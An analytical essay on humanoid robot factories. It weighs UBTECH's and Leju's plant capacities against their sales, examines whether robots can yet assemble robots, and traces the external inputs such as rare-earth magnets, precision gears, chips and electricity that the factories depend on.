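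UBTECH's revenue figures show how different its full-size and small humanoids are. The company took 590 million yuan from full-size humanoids and related services, out of a total of 1.27 billion. Because the 590 million includes services, as iXBT points out, it gives only a ceiling on the average price of a full-size robot, about 640,000 yuan ($95,000). Even if all of UBTECH's other revenue came from small humanoids, they would have averaged less than 45,000 yuan (about $6,600). HK01 describes small humanoids in general as products for research, education, software developers and data collection.

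Liuzhou makes industrial robots, so the relevant half-year figure is 921. At its design speed, the plant could build that many in 19 shifts, or about four working weeks. Doubling 921 to cover a full year gives less than a fifth of the plant's stated capacity.

UBTECH's sales would have to grow more than fivefold to match the new plant's capacity, and its recent figures show little sign of such growth. Sales of full-size robots were up 1,947% on the first half of 2025, but that implies the company sold only 45 in that period. UBTECH also says it delivered more than 1,000 in the whole of 2025, so it must have delivered at least 950 in the second half. On that basis, sales in early 2026 were no higher than in the previous six months. The comparison isn't exact, because deliveries may bunch at the end of the year and the company may count deliveries and sales differently.

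Leju's position is similar. The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026) reports an estimate by the market research firm Counterpoint that just over 22,000 humanoids were shipped worldwide in the same six months. The Chinese companies AgiBot and Unitree shipped about three-quarters of them. Galbot, UBTECH and Leju came next and together shipped about 12%, or some 2,600 robots. Leju shipped the fewest of the three, so it can't have shipped many more than 900. Counterpoint evidently left out most of UBTECH's small robots, because it ranks UBTECH behind Unitree, which shipped just over 7,000.

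### Who would buy them?

Khaama Press cites unnamed analysts who doubt that the world can absorb 10,000 humanoids a year from Liuzhou in the near term, because companies are mostly still running pilots. Their doubt is reasonable for industrial robots but too broad for humanoids as a whole. AgiBot finished its 5,000th robot around the end of 2025 and its 15,000th on 28 June 2026, so it built as many in about six months as Liuzhou is supposed to build in a year. AgiBot says it makes them to fill orders, not to build up stock.

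Most of these robots probably don't do factory work. AgiBot says more than 1,000 of its robots work in industry, shops and services, which may be a small part of the 15,000 it has made. Counterpoint expects service and industrial work to overtake entertainment, performances, data production and research as the main sources of demand over the next five years.

Some of UBTECH's industrial robots also go to customers who want data. By November 2025 the company had announced 2025 orders for its Walker robots worth more than 800 million yuan. UBTECH (2025) said that 159 million yuan of this came from a single contract to supply a data collection centre in Zigong. Robots in such a centre record training data, as Tesla's do in its Academy. This demand will last only while someone will pay for the data or the data makes the robots good enough to sell for other work.

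Factories have been slower to commit. The German research institute MERICS reports in *UBTech* that UBTECH's partnerships with large technology firms have so far gone no further than pilots and concept tests, and that in January 2026 the company itself rated its Walker S2 as at most half as efficient as a human worker.

UBTECH has reasons to expect more. Its founder, Zhou Jian, spoke of a surge in orders when he signed the Siemens agreement. The company launched the Cruzr Y1 only in June 2026, so it can have added little to first-half sales. UBTECH also claimed 13,361 orders for the U1, a lifelike consumer humanoid that starts at 119,800 yuan. But Humanoid Guide's *UBTECH unveils UWORLD U1 humanoids with claimed 13,361 orders* notes that the company gave no delivery timetable and didn't say how many customers had paid. The cheapest U1 is only a partial torso, and UBTECH doesn't list the U1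 among its products for Liuzhou.

Counterpoint expects companies to ship just over 50,000 humanoids worldwide in 2026. The Liuzhou and Foshan plants could together supply 40% of that at their stated capacities, but UBTECH and Leju had about 8% of the market in the first half. Both plants would be busy only if the market grew several times over or UBTECH and Leju took a lot of business from AgiBot and Unitree.

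If a humanoid plant is as cheap to equip as RoboFab, its owner loses little by leaving it half idle and can respond quickly to a large order, so building too much capacity isn't necessarily a mistake. Gasgoo's *UBTech Reports 1.27 Billion Yuan in First-Half Revenue* (2026) reports that UBTECH still lost 339 million yuan in the first half of 2026, 23% less than a year before. Cheap capacity is a poor guide to future output, because a company can announce capacity for 10,000 robots a year without much confidence that it will sell them.

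### Suppliers close by

If the orders come, Chinese plants should be able to get parts more easily than American ones. Pang Jianxin, a vice president of UBTECH, told Global Times that without China's suppliers it would be extremely hard to mass-produce complex components at a competitive cost. Sözcü lists motors, gearboxes, bearings, batteries and sensors among the parts humanoid makers can buy in China, and Chinese companies also dominate the supply of magnets. Tesla relies on the same industry, since all three suppliers it approved in September are Chinese.

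Much of the advantage comes from other products that use similar parts. Foshan alone made more than 46,000 industrial robots in 2025, and China made 635,000 in the first seven months of 2026. At that rate, if each robot has five joints, Chinese robot makers need over five million joint mechanisms a year. Ten thousand humanoids with thirty actuators each would need 300,000, about 6% as many. A gearbox maker can develop a version for humanoids with engineers and machines that its other customers already pay for. A humanoid maker a short drive from the gearbox factory can also try a new design within days and keep fewer parts in stock.

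Steel for motors is one example. According to People's Daily Online, Shougang Zhixin, a steel company in northern China, took a year and more than 600 formulation tests to develop a steel sheet 0.2 millimetres thick for humanoid motors. The sheet loses 20 to 30% less energy than conventional products. The company's chief technician estimates that 10,000 humanoids need about 100 tonnes of this steel, or 10 kilograms each, whereas China made 19.6 million tonnes of electrical steel in 2025. An order of 100 tonnes would hardly pay for a year of research. But Shougang Zhixin already had the laboratory and expertise because it supplies the ten largest makers of electric and plug-in hybrid cars, and it hopes humanoids will become a large market later.

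Li Deping says the network's supply of sensors and of parts that imitate the human body is still underdeveloped, and without common standards a supplier can't make the same joint or sensor for every humanoid company. AgiBot, Unitree, UBTECH and Leju may each need their own version, which would reduce the benefit of having so many robot makers in one country.

Good suppliers also give a humanoid company less reason to make its own parts. They can help Liuzhou and Foshan raise output quickly while leaving most of the human labour in each robot outside the two plants. A Cruzr that unloads pallets inside a plant does not reduce that labour. Some of it is done at a garment workshop in Shanghai, where People's Daily Online met Lei Wen, who sews the padded suits that protect humanoids when they fall.

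## Whether today's robots can assemble a robot

None of the plants described so far has shown a humanoid assembling another humanoid. Other robots can already do much of the work. FANUC's arms assemble new arms, and collaborative arms drive screws into UBTECH's Walkers. It's less clear whether a humanoid could take over the tasks people still do, such as routing cables and plugging in connectors. Humanoids' work so far offers little evidence either way, because nearly all of it has been picking things up and putting them down.

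### From the motor outwards

Building an actuator starts with its motor, and machines have wound motors for decades. A winding machine guides copper wire around the steel teeth of the motor's fixed part at the right tension. The magnets usually go on the part that rotates. They are awkward to handle because they jump towards steel and each other, but a guide that lets each magnet slide only into its own slot solves this. A high-volume plant can use fixed automation for both jobs, while a small one may have a worker set the magnets by hand.

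Closing the gearbox means pressing in the bearings, meshing the gears, adding grease and bolting the housing shut. A press can measure the force as a bearing goes in and reject the unit if the force rises too early, and BotQ has a machine for the grease. All these steps suit machines when a factory makes thousands of identical gearboxes.

Agility's workers drive screws by hand, while UBTECH's have machines to help them. Driving a screw suits a machine if the hole is in a known place and the tool can reach it, but screws deep inside a half-finished torso are harder.

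People do most of the rest. On Leju's line in Foshan, technicians take part in the wiring and the calibration of sensors. Soft covers stretch and fold, so pulling one over a robot's arm is probably a job for people almost everywhere. In calibration, software can take the measurements while the robot moves through a set of test positions, but a technician has to work out what is wrong when the measurements don't fit.

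A humanoid would most likely do such jobs with a learned policy, which is control software trained through examples or practice instead of programmed by an engineer. Published accounts of the humanoid plants don't describe a learned policy doing any of these jobs in regular production.

### Why cables and connectors are hard

If a humanoid's shoulder is off by a tenth of a degree and its arm is stretched out 70 centimetres, its hand will be 1.2 millimetres out of place. Errors in the elbow and wrist add to this, as does any swaying of the legs. A small connector may need to line up within a few tenths of a millimetre. Cameras can correct most of the error, but the hand often hides the connector during the last centimetre, so the robot has to rely on touch. It must push hard enough for the connector to click, but a hard push at a slight angle can bend a pin.

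Bearings and shafts need even closer fits, often a few hundredths of a millimetre, and a shaft that tilts slightly in its hole will jam. A person wiggles it free without thinking. Robots that can measure force can do something similar. FANUC's two-armed assembly robot did so in the 1990s, but engineers had set it up for one known product.

Cables bend, so the robot can't rely on finding them in the same position twice. Whoever installs a cable also has to leave enough slack for the joint to move, but not so much that the joint pinches the cable.

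Research groups have trained single robot arms, through practice, to insert plugs and similar parts, sometimes with very few failures. The arms normally handle a few known parts on a prepared bench, whereas a worker in final assembly reaches into the robot's crowded body and does many different jobs. A laboratory success rate for inserting one plug is therefore useful for judging that step, but it is weak evidence that robots can assemble a whole robot.

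UBTECH's published research results are for an easier job, unloading goods. One of its systems for this uses a vision-language-action model, an AI model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. Kiến Thức's *Trung Quốc xây nhà máy 10.000 robot mỗi năm* reports that the system succeeded 75% of the time in the laboratory. The article adds that UBTECH hasn't fully published how long its robots run without stopping or how often people have to step in.

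### A hundred steps at 99%

Assembling a robot takes many steps in a row, so even a small error rate compounds. If each of 100 steps succeeds 99% of the time, and failures are independent, the robot doing the assembly completes all of them without an error only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). At UBTECH's 75% success rate, it would complete ten steps in a row about 6% of the time.

Installing the screws alone requires a far higher success rate, because a Walker contains more than 2,000 of them. If 99.9% of screws go in correctly, only about 14% of robots will have no badly installed screws. At 99.99%, the share rises to about 82%.

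Figure's first-pass yield gives a rough idea of what people and fixed automation achieve together. Suppose a Figure 03 takes 1,000 operations to build, a number made up for illustration. To get 80% of robots through without rework, the plant could make only about one mistake in every 4,500 operations. The actual assembly error rate would have to be even lower, because bad parts also cause some failures.

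These figures apply if nobody notices a mistake until the end. If a robot could detect every failed step and retry it once with the same 99% chance of success, only one step in 10,000 would still be wrong, and 99% of the 100-step assemblies would come out right. If it detected only nine failures out of ten and retried those once, about 90% of assemblies would be free of errors.

Retrying works less well when the failures aren't independent. If a connector doesn't fit because its pins are bent, the second attempt will fail too. A failed attempt may also do damage. A robot can pick up a box it has dropped, but a screw that goes in crooked can ruin the thread in an expensive casting. Some faults are hard to detect, such as a half-inserted connector that still passes an electrical test. Plants limit the damage by testing modules before final assembly, so that a mistake ruins an actuator and not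 a whole robot.

Another option is to keep a person on call. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a 100-step assembly has one failure on average, so a line that finished a robot every ten minutes would need help six times an hour. If each repair took five minutes, one person could handle them all in half of each hour, which would save a company most of the labour on a line that might otherwise need hundreds of people. But the line would still stop if that person left, so an industry that has to run without people needs much higher reliability than a profitable factory does.

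### Figure 02 in BMW's body shop

The best-documented factory job for a humanoid is Figure's work at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. The older Figure 02 worked on BMW's cars there in 2025, and Figure 03 came to the plant only in 2026, for a different job. Press accounts sometimes mix up the models.

Figure 02 took sheet-metal parts from racks or bins and placed them on a fixture, where ordinary industrial arms welded them together. Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* describes an 11-month deployment with ten-hour weekday shifts. The robots ran for more than 1,250 hours, loaded more than 90,000 parts and contributed to more than 30,000 BMW X3s. Assembly Magazine (2025) reports that two robots took part.

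The robots placed 90,000 parts in loads of three, or one load for each car. Their contribution to the production of 30,000 cars was therefore to place three pieces of metal for each one. They had to place the parts to within 5 millimetres, which is demanding for a walking machine but more than a hundred times looser than the fit of a typical bearing.

Figure gives its targets in detail but doesn't say how often the robots met them. A full cycle was supposed to take 84 seconds, including 37 seconds for loading. More than 99% of loads per shift were supposed to have all three parts in place, without anyone having to pause or reset the robot. At 84 seconds a cycle, a ten-hour shift has about 430 loads, so a robot that only just met the 99% target would get about four wrong. To meet the target of no interventions as well, it would have to correct those mistakes itself.

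Figure's totals of 30,000 loads in 1,250 hours average out to one load every 150 seconds, compared with the required 84. The robot may have spent part of that time waiting for the line, so we can't tell from the totals whether it kept up the required pace.

In February 2025, Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, exaggerated what its robots could do. He wrote that Figure had a "fleet" of robots performing "end-to-end operations" for BMW. A BMW spokesman told Fortune that only one robot at a time was working there, and that until some time in March it had only practised outside production hours. It then moved to live production, but still did the same single chore. Fortune's report doesn't contradict Figure's later total of 30,000 cars, which BMW has also confirmed, because it was published in April, before the robots could have contributed to most of them.

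The hardware results may be more useful than the number of cars. Figure says it had few hardware failures and that the forearm failed most often. The forearm had to fit three joints, a circuit board and moving cables into a small, hot space. Tesla has had similar trouble with Optimus's hands. Assembly-line work would strain a humanoid's forearms more, since inserting parts requires more force and more precise wrist movements than placing sheet metal.

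### What Figure 03 has done

Figure 03 started logistics work at Spartanburg in June 2026. According to BMW Group (2026), parts arrive unsorted in large containers, and the robot picks them out and sorts them into a trolley. An automated vehicle then takes the trolley to the assembly workers, who get the parts in the order they need them. A humanoid factory has plenty of jobs like this. Sorting parts is harder than loading sheet metal in at least one way, because the parts may have shifted or be partly hidden under others. The robot also has to pull a heavy cart.

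Figure calls this the "first demonstration" of such work at the plant, but gives no hours, speeds or error rates. In *Figuring out humanoid logistics at Spartanburg*, BMW told Automotive Logistics that it was still validating the robot and gathering experience, and wouldn't say how many robots it might use later. The same article says Figure will put its own robots on the BotQ production line "this year", but this is most likely an old promise, since the article also repeats Figure's capacity and supply targets from March 2025.

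The package-sorting run of May 2026 provides better numbers. Figure streamed it live for about 200 hours, with Figure 03 robots taking turns and leaving to charge after three or four hours. Yeniçağ reports that they sorted 249,560 packages, which is one every 2.9 seconds. That would be a brisk pace for a person to keep up for a whole shift.

The total doesn't show how many packages the robots handled correctly. Humanoid.guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream* quotes a critic who saw some packages placed with the barcode facing the wrong way and one knocked off the belt. She also pointed out that the robots did only a small part of the sorting work in a real logistics centre. At this speed, an error rate of 1% would mean 12 mistakes an hour. Sending a package with a hidden barcode round again is much easier than finding a badly seated connector in a finished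 robot.

Even so, 200 hours of live video is much better evidence than a short edited clip, because viewers can see the failures. Clips are especially misleading when the robot looks like a person. In *The skeptic's guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* (Ars Technica, 2026), Jonathan Hurst of Agility said that people may just find a robot arm's dance move cool, but are more likely to draw the wrong conclusions when a humanoid does the same move.

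Figure also had a Figure 03 walk 560 kilometres on a treadmill over nine days, powered through a cable. The legs' endurance is impressive, but the forearms were the weak point at BMW, and an assembly robot could spend most of its day standing in one place.

### UBTECH's half a worker

UBTECH has been more candid about its robots' speed than most of its competitors. In January 2026, its chief brand officer, Michael Tam, estimated that the Walker S2 was 30 to 50% as efficient as a person, and only at certain tasks, such as stacking boxes and checking quality. The Irish Times' *Robots only half as efficient as humans, says leading Chinese producer* (2026) also reports that a person had to change the robot's hand when it switched tasks. UBTECH hoped to develop a hand for many tasks that year and to reach 80% of human performance by 2027.

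A robot can make up for some of this by working longer. If a Walker S2 ran for 20 hours a day, it would do 6 to 10 hours of a person's work, or roughly one shift. At 80% of a person's hourly output, it would do two shifts' work. Kelvin Lau of the investment bank Daiwa similarly says 80% might be enough, since robots don't need breaks or holidays. MERICS notes that the Walker S2 can swap its own battery, which lets it work almost continuously.

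Long hours help less on a line with a fixed pace. If a station's job takes a person nine minutes and the line moves every ten, a robot at half speed would need 18 minutes and one at 30% speed would need 30. The plant would need two or three robots working in parallel. The extra robots would cost money and take up floor space, but this is an ordinary planning problem.

Robots that work more slowly than people could still copy themselves quickly if they could do every assembly task. In the Apollo example, a robot working at human speed could assemble a copy in five days, so at 30 to 50% of that speed it would need 10 to 17 days. But Tam's figures cover only a few of the easiest tasks. A reliable way of plugging in cables, even a slow one, would therefore bring robot-built robots closer than an improvement from 50% to 80% of human speed at stacking boxes.

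UBTECH says that Walker S2s do "precision handling and assembly operations" in a wind-power factory in China, but the examples it gives are closer to handling. The robots remove sleeves from bolts, sort the bolts onto a conveyor and move trays. The company also lists tightening screws with an electric screwdriver among its robots' factory tasks. Tightening screws is a real assembly step, but no one can judge whether the robot is useful unless UBTECH reports how many screws it drives in a shift and how many go in wrong.

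Other companies' factory work looks similar. In a live broadcast in July 2025, a team of AgiBot's robots moved more than 800 boxes per shift between assembly stations, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai-made robots become full-time factory workers* (2025). Marco Wang of the research firm Interact Analysis told the Financial Times (in a report carried by the Irish Times) that most humanoid deployments in China were in government-sponsored research centres.

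### Could the robot be easier to build?

Optimists can reply that robots don't have to master every operation that people do today, because engineers can remove the hardest ones. Figure has already done this in the wrist of Figure 03, where the motor controllers communicate directly with the main computer. This let Figure drop the circuit board and moving cables that Figure 02 had there. It made the change mainly for reliability, but the change also left fewer cables to route during assembly.

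Engineers can redesign the workplace too. In Liuzhou, rotating worktables make it possible to work on a robot from different angles (曹, 2026, *Weltweit erste intelligente Fabrik für humanoide Roboter nimmt die Produktion auf*). If a simpler design cuts the 100 steps to 50, and better access raises the success rate per step from 99% to 99.5%, the share of robots finished without an error rises from 37% to 78%, before any retries.

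This is a good argument that robots will do more of the assembly, but a weaker argument that those robots will be humanoids. A product with easy-to-reach screws and few cables is also easier for a fixed arm to assemble, and the arm is faster and more precise than a humanoid. Lau expects humanoids to be useful in factories that weren't designed for automation, but the owner of a new humanoid plant can design the building, the line and the product together. Humanoids might get only the leftover jobs in such a plant.

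Closure doesn't depend on whether the assembler is humanoid, provided that the robot industry can also make the arms, presses and winding machines. The industry then has to copy more kinds of machine, but each does a job that engineers already know how to automate.

Optimists also reply, with some justification, that control is improving quickly. In early 2025 a single Figure robot was practising one chore at BMW outside production hours, and 15 months later Figure could stream its robots sorting packages for 200 hours. UBTECH also expects the robots already in factories to supply data that improves later ones. But the speeds of the two Figure jobs aren't comparable, because sheet metal has to be placed within 5 millimetres and a package only has to lie the right way up. Nearly all of the measured progress is in handling. Some of it should carry over to assembly, since both need good vision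 and hand control, but connectors also require a sense of force that sorting packages hardly tests.

Designs that are easy to assemble can be hard to take apart. Glue and snap-together joints reduce the number of screws, but they make it harder to open a robot that fails its final test. Figure stopped using its Figure 02 robots by the end of September 2026. According to Yeniçağ, most of them went to a foundry in Finland for recycling because their custom parts were difficult to remove.

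## What the factories must get from outside

A humanoid plant whose robots did all the assembly would still stop without deliveries. Its parts and materials come from mines, chemical works, grinding shops and chip plants on several continents, and it also needs machines, electricity, repairs and engineers. An exact list of these inputs is hard to compile, partly because private robot companies see no need to publish their parts lists, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, told the American government in *RFI Response Section 232 National Security Investigation of Imports of Robotics*. But the main inputs are well known, and statistics on similar industries give a rough idea of how much a plant buys.

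### Magnets

Nearly every motor in a humanoid contains permanent magnets, usually made of an alloy of neodymium, iron and boron. Alden, in *The robot boom has a magnet problem*, puts the amount at 2 to 4.5 kilograms per robot. Neodymium and the similar metal praseodymium give the magnet its strength, and a little dysprosium or terbium keeps it working when the motor gets hot. All four are rare earths, a group of 17 metals that are fairly plentiful in the Earth's crust but seldom concentrated enough to mine at a profit.

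Miners dig up the ore, and a plant crushes it and sorts out the useful minerals. Separating the rare earths from one another is difficult because they are chemically so alike. A plant typically passes them through a long series of tanks, and each tank shifts the mixture slightly towards one element. Other plants then turn the separated oxides into metal with an electric current, melt the metal with iron and boron, and grind the alloy to powder. A press lines up the grains in a magnetic field and squeezes them into a block. A furnace then sinters the block, heating it until the grains fuse without melting.

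Chinese companies dominate every stage of the rare earth supply chain, especially the later ones. According to *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*, an overview by the International Energy Agency (IEA), China accounted for 60% of mining, 91% of refining and 94% of magnet production in 2024. In 2005 it made only about half of the world's rare earth magnets.

Machines do most of the physical work in a magnet plant, but opening one takes specialized equipment and expertise as well as ore and money. The IEA says that very few companies outside China make the equipment, such as separation cells and alignment presses, and that delivery can take several years. It also lists gaps in knowledge, including a lack of the practical experience needed to make magnets that meet industrial specifications. Timothy B. Lee made a similar point about chip plants.

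In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and for magnets that contain them. Exports fell sharply for two months, and some car makers outside China slowed production or briefly shut plants. Elon Musk said the restrictions had also affected Optimus, according to *Tesla's robotics ambitions rest on the knife edge of US-China trade relations* in Tom's Hardware.

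In October 2025 China added five elements to the list and extended the rules to foreign products that contain Chinese rare earths. It suspended these newer rules a month later, and in November 2026 it extended the suspension until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). But the April 2025 rules are still in force. Exporters must apply for a licence case by case to sell any of the seven elements abroad, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). An American humanoid maker can therefore buy heat-resistant magnets from China in late 2026, but only with a Chinese official's approval.

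Humanoid robots need fairly small amounts of rare earths. Alden calculates that the world would have to make 26 million humanoids a year to use as much dysprosium and terbium as electric vehicles did in 2025. Ten million robots a year, Tesla's long-term goal for Austin, would take about 12% of the present world supply of those two metals and a tenth of the neodymium and praseodymium. Refineries outside China already produce enough neodymium and praseodymium for nearly nine million robots, although other industries need these metals too. For a plant making thousands of robots a year, the difficulty is getting Chinese magnets, not a world shortage of rare earths.

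Engineers can also use fewer rare earths. Motors with ferrite magnets, a cheap ceramic based on iron oxide, have to be about 30% heavier to produce the same torque. Alden thinks they would probably work in most joints but not in the small ones in the hands. A higher gear ratio would also let a smaller motor with smaller magnets move the same load.

### Screws, bearings and gearboxes

Robots with more gearing need more precise parts. Western humanoids tend to use harmonic drives, compact gearboxes in which an oval plug turns inside a thin, flexible ring of teeth. Chinese humanoids more often use large motors with little gearing, because their makers can get cheap magnets. Some humanoids also have roller screws, which convert a motor's rotation into straight-line motion.

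All these parts, and the bearings that support them, are hard to make because they must be ground precisely after hardening. A machine tool cuts the part roughly to shape and a furnace hardens it, but the heat distorts the steel slightly, so a grinding machine takes off the last few hundredths of a millimetre with an abrasive wheel. The wheel wears down as it cuts, and both the steel and the machine expand as they warm up, which makes the final size hard to control. An error of a few thousandths of a millimetre can make a bearing noisy or shorten its life.

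Automatic gauges correct much of this, so a plant that makes one size of bearing by the million needs few people at the machines. It still needs people to set up the machines for a new part and find out why a batch went wrong. A humanoid maker that keeps changing its design creates a lot of that work for its suppliers.

Analysts disagree about whether precision parts will limit humanoid production. The consultancy Adamas Intelligence, in *Humanoid robots and the future of motors and NdFeB markets*, warns that gears and bearings may constrain the supply of robot motors. Alden says precision gearboxes are not a bottleneck for Western robot makers. Both could be right, since Adamas is writing about a market of millions of robots a year and Alden mostly about present supply. The newsletter The Body Problem reports that one emerging Chinese gear maker, Han's Motion, produced over 80,000 units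 in 2023. If each humanoid used 15, that would be enough for about 5,300 robots, roughly half the stated capacity of UBTECH's Liuzhou plant.

Closure is harder because grinding machines themselves contain precise screws and bearings. If an industry makes its own grinding machines, each generation will be slightly less accurate than the last unless a person or a measuring machine corrects the errors.

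### Chips

A humanoid contains a powerful processor to run its AI, memory chips, and dozens of simpler chips in its motor controllers, cameras and battery. Tesla has designed a processor called AI5 for Optimus. It plans to have the chip made by the Taiwanese company TSMC and by Samsung at a plant in Texas, according to the iXBT report *Илон Маск может купить 100 передовых литографов ASML для своего мегазавода Terafab* (2026).

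Tesla's AI5 chip shows how robots compete with data centres for chips. Musk cut each processor's memory from 144 to 96 gigabytes because memory was scarce. Tesla expected mass production in 2027, but Taiwanese media report that it may be delayed because Tesla's manufacturing partner is giving its limited share of TSMC's capacity to more profitable orders from Microsoft and Google.

To make a processor, a plant starts with a polished disc of very pure silicon, called a wafer. Machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film, project a pattern onto it, and etch the pattern into the surface or fill it with another material. They repeat this for dozens of layers over several months. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which cost about $400 million each. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes them.

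Robotic carriers already move wafers around a modern chip plant, so few people handle the product. People mostly keep the machines running, trace the causes of defects, and design the next process. Technicians employed by the machine makers do a good part of this work.

### What Terafab would change

Tesla and SpaceX want to make their own chips at Terafab, a complex in Grimes County, Texas, that would put photomasks, logic chips, memory, packaging and testing on one site. NTN24's *¿Qué es Terafab?* reports that work on the first phase began in October 2026 and that the companies promise at least 3,000 jobs for an initial investment of $16.8 billion. That is about $5.6 million per job. All four phases could cost up to $119 billion, according to the planning documents.

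Terafab has told equipment makers that it wants to process a million wafers a month after 2032, about 300,000 of them for logic chips and the rest for memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's Terafab targets 1 million wafers a month after 2032*. Mass production should start in the second half of 2028. New plants of this kind usually take three years or more to go from planning to volume production, and neither Tesla nor SpaceX has made chips before. Musk called the dates "very aggressive" and said he put "big error bars" on them.

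Robots would use very little of this output. Suppose a wafer yields 100 good AI5-class processors, an illustrative figure, and each robot needs one. A million robots would then take 10,000 wafers, or about one day's logic-chip production at Terafab's target rate. Most of the plant's chips would have to go elsewhere, and SpaceX wants many of them for data centres in space.

Terafab would still depend on outside suppliers for its equipment. Its team told ASML in the summer of 2026 that it might need up to 100 EUV machines, worth about $40 billion, between 2027 and 2030, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 in *馬斯克晶圓雄心！傳Terafab向ASML提出採購100台EUV、價值400億美元*. ASML's forecasts included little of this demand because insiders thought the plan too ambitious. At least one machine due at the end of 2026 may arrive late. Terafab has also approached suppliers in Japan and South Korea, and Intel staff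 are helping it choose equipment.

If the plan works, Tesla will buy chip-making machines instead of chips. Its chip supply will be more secure, but Tesla will then depend on the companies that make the machines, which are even harder to copy than chips.

Chip makers also need unusual materials, such as gallium and germanium. China banned their sale to the United States but has suspended the ban until 27 January 2027, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Exporters still need licences and may not sell to the American military.

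### Battery cells and sensors

Battery cells should be easier to secure than chips, because car makers buy so many that large, highly automated plants already exist. An electric car with a 65 kilowatt-hour battery uses as much battery capacity as 29 Figure 03 robots. A cell plant mixes powders into a paste, coats the paste onto metal foil, then dries, rolls and cuts the foil. Machines wind or stack the layers, seal them in a case with a liquid electrolyte, and charge the cells for the first time.

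The raw materials and know-how are less secure. China's suspended rules of October 2025 also cover some lithium-battery technology and graphite materials, and a cell's negative electrode is usually made of graphite.

Factories already make cameras and motion sensors like a humanoid's in huge numbers for phones. Force and touch sensors are harder to obtain because few other products need them in the same form. A small supplier may glue and calibrate them largely by hand. As with the gears, the supplier can automate this work once it has large orders for a fixed design.

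### Machines, moulds and buildings

A humanoid plant also gets its equipment from outside. When Figure set up BotQ, its engineers had to design and buy the fixtures for the assembly line. Its reliability team needed high-temperature ovens, special machines for testing actuators, and equipment for finding out why parts failed.

BotQ's moulded parts depend on complex steel moulds. A toolmaker programs a machine to cut the steel, finishes the surfaces, tries the mould in a press, measures the first parts and corrects the mould. Someone has to judge whether a warped part needs a different mould, a cooler press or a different plastic. Software can help with that judgement, and a robot could load the steel, but each new mould is a one-off, so automation is less worthwhile than on an assembly line.

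Closure has gone further for machine tools. FANUC's robots help build the machine tools that make robot parts, though those tools still contain chips that FANUC buys.

The factories also need someone to construct their buildings. Construction is poorly suited to robots because the site changes every day, materials get wet or bent, and much of the work takes place in cramped spaces above the floor. A plant could keep operating in the same building for decades, but doubling the industry would require twice as many buildings, along with the roads and power lines to serve them.

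Land and permits also come from people. Terafab's plans for water and power caused an outcry at a public hearing in Grimes County, according to Jalopnik's *SpaceX And Tesla Are Building A Massive New Factory* (2026). The county still exempted the project from property tax in exchange for $10 million upfront and $20 million a year for 35 years.

### Electricity

Robot workers don't use much power. A Figure 03 draws roughly half a kilowatt, so a 20-hour shift uses about 10 kilowatt-hours. If Optimus used the same amount, the 14,300 robots that could staff Tesla's Fremont line would need 6 megawatts on average, which two or three large wind turbines could supply.

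Producing the materials takes far more energy. Smelting a kilogram of aluminium takes about 15 kilowatt-hours of electricity, so smelting the 20 kilograms that a humanoid might contain would use as much as the robot does in a month of work. Chip plants, steelworks and battery plants add to this.

Terafab is due to run on natural gas generators and take its water from a nearby reservoir. The generators free the plant from the public grid, but they need a constant supply of gas and someone to maintain them. A solar farm with batteries would need no fuel, which could matter more than price to an industry trying to operate without people.

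### Repair, engineering and data

Repair is in some ways a larger job than final assembly, because the plant must maintain every machine it uses as well as its robots. A repairer must find the fault, reach it without breaking anything else, and check that the repair has worked. Two broken robots rarely need exactly the same repair, so a robot learns less from practice on one fault than from practice at one assembly station.

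Engineers plan the work that the plant repeats. At BotQ they divide the assembly into stations, choose the tools, decide how to test each part, and ask the robot's designers for changes that would save time. AI systems could probably take over much of this work, since a lot of it is done on a computer. They would still need hands to try out a fixture or measure a part that doesn't fit.

People also supply training data. Recording as much as Figure receives each day would take about 14,600 people working eight-hour shifts. This dependence could end sooner than most of the others. A company can copy data for almost nothing, so it needs to record a skill only once, and robots good enough to practise can produce their own data.

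As long as suppliers want payment, the factories also need money from customers, investors or their owner. An owner with enough money could use all the robots to expand the industry and sell none, as Figure and Tesla already do on a small scale with their training fleets.

### How much a fully automated plant would supply itself

Car making is a reasonable stand-in for humanoid making, since both assemble thousands of bought parts into a machine with motors, batteries and computers. Purchased energy, materials and services made up 78.6% of American vehicle makers' total costs in 2022, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Intermediate Inputs Share for Manufacturing*. The share has stayed between 71% and 81% since 1987, even though car makers installed many robots in that time.

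The other 21% is value added, which the American statistics agency BEA defines as the value of the labour and capital an industry uses in production. The Bureau of Labor Statistics series *Combined Inputs Costs for Manufacturing* gives total costs of $385.7 billion for 2022, and its *Capital Costs for Manufacturing* gives $55.1 billion for the use of buildings, equipment, land and stock. Capital is therefore about 14% of costs, which leaves roughly 7% for labour.

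Now suppose that a humanoid plant has the same cost structure and that robots it made itself do every job inside it. It still buys its building, its other machines and all the inputs that a car maker buys. Its robots replace labour worth 7% of the cost of each new robot and the other 93% still comes from outside, so its closure by value is about 7%.

The estimate depends on where the plant's boundary lies. If the plant also built all its own equipment and buildings, and owned its land, its closure would rise to 21%. A company that makes more of its own parts could have an even higher closure. Bought inputs made up only 56% of costs for a group of general-purpose machinery makers in 2022, so a plant like theirs that also built all its own equipment would reach 44%.

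Other American statistics give car makers a somewhat higher share of the value of their cars, but most of it still comes from outside the plant. The Federal Reserve's *Industrial Production and Capacity Utilization* puts vehicle makers' value added at $92.3 billion in 2021. That is 29% of their total costs, compared with 20% by the Bureau of Labor Statistics' method, probably because the Federal Reserve's figure includes some services that the companies bought. In the Census Bureau's *Annual Survey of Manufactures*, materials were 66% of the value of shipments in 2021 for all transport equipment, which includes aircraft and car parts.

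Agility's cost targets for Digit imply a small share for assembly labour too.

### Why value is a poor measure of dependence

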